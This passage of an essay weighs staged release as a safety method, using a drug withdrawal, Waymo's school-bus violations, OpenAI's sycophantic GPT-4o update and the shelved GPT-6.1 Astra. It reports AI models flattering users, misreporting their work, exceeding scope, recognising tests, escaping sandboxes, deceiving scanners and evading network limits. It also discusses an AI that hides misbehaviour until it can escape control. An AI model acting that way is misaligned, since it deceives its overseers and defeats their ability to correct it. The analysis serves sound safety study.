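About 2,500 patients took troglitazone in clinical trials, and none had liver failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in January 1997, and roughly two million Americans took it before Warner-Lambert withdrew it in March 2000. In *Troglitazone-Induced Liver Failure* (2003), David Graham and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 94 reported cases of liver failure.

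Ninety-four cases among two million people is about one in 21,000. At that rate, trials of 2,500 patients had an 11% chance of including at least one case. The true rate was higher because doctors report only some of the harms they see. Many trial patients also took the drug for a shorter time than patients at home did. A trial could therefore have no cases of liver failure even if the drug would later cause it in many people.

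The trials had produced a warning, though. A liver enzyme rose to more than three times the normal limit in 1.9% of patients on troglitazone, compared with 0.6% of those on a placebo. High enzyme levels are a sign of liver stress and usually return to normal. They were a milder form of the harm, common enough to appear in a trial.

After reports of liver failure, the British distributor withdrew troglitazone in December 1997, within months of its launch, but the US authorities kept it on the market and advised doctors to test patients' livers regularly. Graham's team found in 2001 that fewer than 5% of patients were getting all the recommended tests by their third month. Even monthly tests might have missed the danger, because the later review found that 19 patients had gone from normal liver function to irreversible damage within a month.

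AI developers have some advantages over drug regulators. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count exactly how many times people have used it and can search the conversations for failures. It can also withdraw the model within hours, while patients may still have a withdrawn drug at home. But a drug's composition stays the same, so reports from 1997 are still evidence about it in 2000. Liver failure in one patient also doesn't make it more likely in another, whereas people who break a chatbot's safeguards can post instructions for others to follow.

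### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has expanded its driverless taxi service city by city. Its published safety data covered 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that mileage alone is an impractical way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 127 million miles would give a 95% upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

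Mileage is even weaker evidence about a failure that can happen only in one situation. In the autumn of 2025, reports emerged that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Austin school district documented 19 cases and schools in Atlanta another six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

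Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 20,000 miles, so that 127 million miles include only 6,350 meetings. Even if every one had gone well, the upper bound on the violation rate would have been about one in 2,100 meetings. This is a reason to calculate reliability separately for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* does.

Waymo said it had finished updating the software in all affected cars in November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. On 19 December, a camera recorded another violation in Austin. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that by then the district's cameras had caught at least 22 violations that school year, seven of them with children visible. Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, and that their behaviour near buses had improved materially.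 The comparison with human drivers may be right, but it doesn't measure how safely the cars behave around school buses.

In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the fix. This supports Littlewood and Wright's decision to give a fix no credit until there is evidence that the repaired system works. It doesn't prove that the update made the cars worse, because the period after it was longer and people may have been watching more closely.

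Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026. The strength of this evidence depends on how many stopped buses its cars have encountered since then, and schools were on holiday for much of those eight months. It also depends on whether a camera or police officer would have recorded a violation, and whether a citation would have followed.

Waymo acted faster on two other faults. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road, and the company restricted the fleet's operation in bad weather the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It then took its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix to stop them entering closed construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. In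 both cases Waymo restricted when or where its cars drove instead of relying on an untested repair, and it could do so at once because it owns every car.

An AI company can narrow access in a similar way, for example by disabling an agent's payment tool while leaving the rest running. It can do this only for models on its own servers, because it can't take back weights that anyone can download. Chatbot failures also have fewer witnesses than a car passing a school bus, which is seen by a driver, several children and perhaps a camera. A chatbot gives dangerous advice in private, to someone who may be grateful for it.

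### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through a process that included a small user trial.

OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial when it tested them one at a time. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

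The combined update generally looked good in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use, the users seemed to like the new version.

A sycophantic model would probably do well in a staged release that measures whether users are pleased. Suppose that a harmless update has a 60% chance of pleasing users and a sycophantic one has an 80% chance. A good result then multiplies the odds that the update is harmless by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The result is slight evidence that the update is sycophantic, and running the same trial with ten times as many users would not have helped.

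OpenAI had a better signal from some of its expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company chose to follow the positive measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release hardly had stages. OpenAI began it on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and spent the next two days monitoring early use. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day. The company noticed and reversed the failure within a week, but only after exposing everyone who used the model. If it had limited the release to 5% of users for those two days, it might have avoided most of the harm. But it might also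 have missed the problem, if it needed a large volume of complaints to be convinced.

OpenAI has since said that it will treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers looking for faults should notice more than ordinary users, but they may not include the people most at risk from a chatbot that agrees with everything.

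### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI staged the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra by limiting both who could use it and what it could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The company kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days leave little time for slow failures to appear, and selected organisations use a model differently from the public. Withholding the most dangerous abilities still limits how bad a failure can be, even if nobody notices it.

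Later that month, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

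The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds, from the same report, that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name. Without the names or the scores, outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell or whether OpenAI had set the bar in advance.

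The case also shows why one version's safety record should not be carried over to the next. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model a difficult or impossible task and the chance to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet within weeks, the company found that the next version of Astra fell short on staying within scope.

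On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

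Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so a similar weakness in the released GPT-6.2 is concerning. However, the system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the shelved model. The episode does show that OpenAI was willing to miss a planned launch because of its tests.

### When the first failure comes too late

Staged release doesn't prevent the first failure, so its value depends on how much harm that failure causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first failure of the most dangerous systems could kill everyone. Researchers normally learn by trying something, seeing it fail and trying again, but he argues that with an AI capable of overpowering humanity, they have to succeed on the first critical try. Tests on weaker systems may not prepare them for that try, because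 methods that control a weak system can stop working when it becomes much more capable.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Building something, looking for problems and fixing them works well in most of engineering. It fails if AI abilities grow so quickly that the first serious problem leaves no time for a second attempt, or if nobody sees the problem. For example, a deceptive AI might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Each stage of a release would then be equally likely to go without visible problems whether the AI was safe or not, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

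A problem can stay hidden even when an AI isn't deceptive. Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether the design makes it easy to build a bomb. The generator works and the user is satisfied, so monitoring for complaints doesn't reveal the problem. Wentworth also thinks that training AIs on human approval makes hidden problems more likely, because it rewards whatever looks good to people. A mild example is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained partly on users' approval and then tested by measuring users' approval.

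Wentworth's main conclusion is that alignment researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error isn't enough. He argues that if it is enough, humanity will probably be fine anyway. Someone can accept this view of research priorities and still want every model released in stages.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, accepts Yudkowsky's point that there may be a critical try that has to succeed. But he argues that people can learn a lot about alignment before then. Weaker systems can show many of the same problems, which researchers can study in experiments without waiting for a disaster.

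OpenAI argues for gradual deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It reasons that if AI improves continuously, each system is the best available preparation for the next one, and society has time to adapt. Holding a model back has a downside on this view, because the next model released to the public will be a bigger jump from the last one.

Events in 2026 support part of this reply, because they included the kind of early, limited failures that Christiano expects. OpenAI's agents broke out of sandboxes, deceived scanners and attacked another company, and people noticed before any AI could do irreparable harm. OpenAI paused its long-running model after much smaller breaches. But these events can't show that every dangerous tendency will appear early, since the evidence wouldn't include a tendency that an AI had successfully hidden. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on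 the test built from the Hugging Face incident, which could be because OpenAI fixed the problem or partly because the model recognised the test.

Who is right therefore depends on the kind of failure. Learning from use works if someone will detect the failure soon, it can do only limited damage before then, the developer can stop it, and it is likely to appear first in a mild form.

| Failure | Detected soon? | Limited damage? | Can the developer stop it? | Mild form first? |
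|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters its users | Yes, if someone measures it | Usually | Yes, by restoring an older version | Yes |
| A driverless car passes a stopped school bus | Often, by camera | Yes, to one street | Yes, by restricting the fleet | Usually |
| A chatbot gives an expert attacker the missing step for a biological weapon | Perhaps only after an attack | No | No, once the attacker has it | Possibly, as failed attempts |
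| An agent behaves well until it can escape control | No | No | No | Not reliably |

A "limited" failure can still be fatal. If a car hits and kills a child, a recall can't undo the death, but the company can still prevent the next accident. For failures like those in the first two rows, refusing to release anything until tests prove it safe would mean waiting for evidence that tests can't provide. For those in the last two, Yudkowsky and Wentworth are right that an early stage without failures is a poor reason to continue. The case for release would have to rest on other grounds, such as barriers that work even if the model tries to get past them.

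Developers can sometimes move a failure up the table by monitoring whole tasks, which makes it easier to detect, and by restricting permissions tightly, which limits the damage. They also need to respond quickly. Mint reports that when another OpenAI model got round a network restriction during training on 20 September, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. An agent that could do serious damage in an hour would need a monitor that could stop it automatically.

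The stages also have to begin before public release. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in an internal evaluation, and the network breach came from a model still in training. A plan that limits exposure only from launch day would not have covered either incident.
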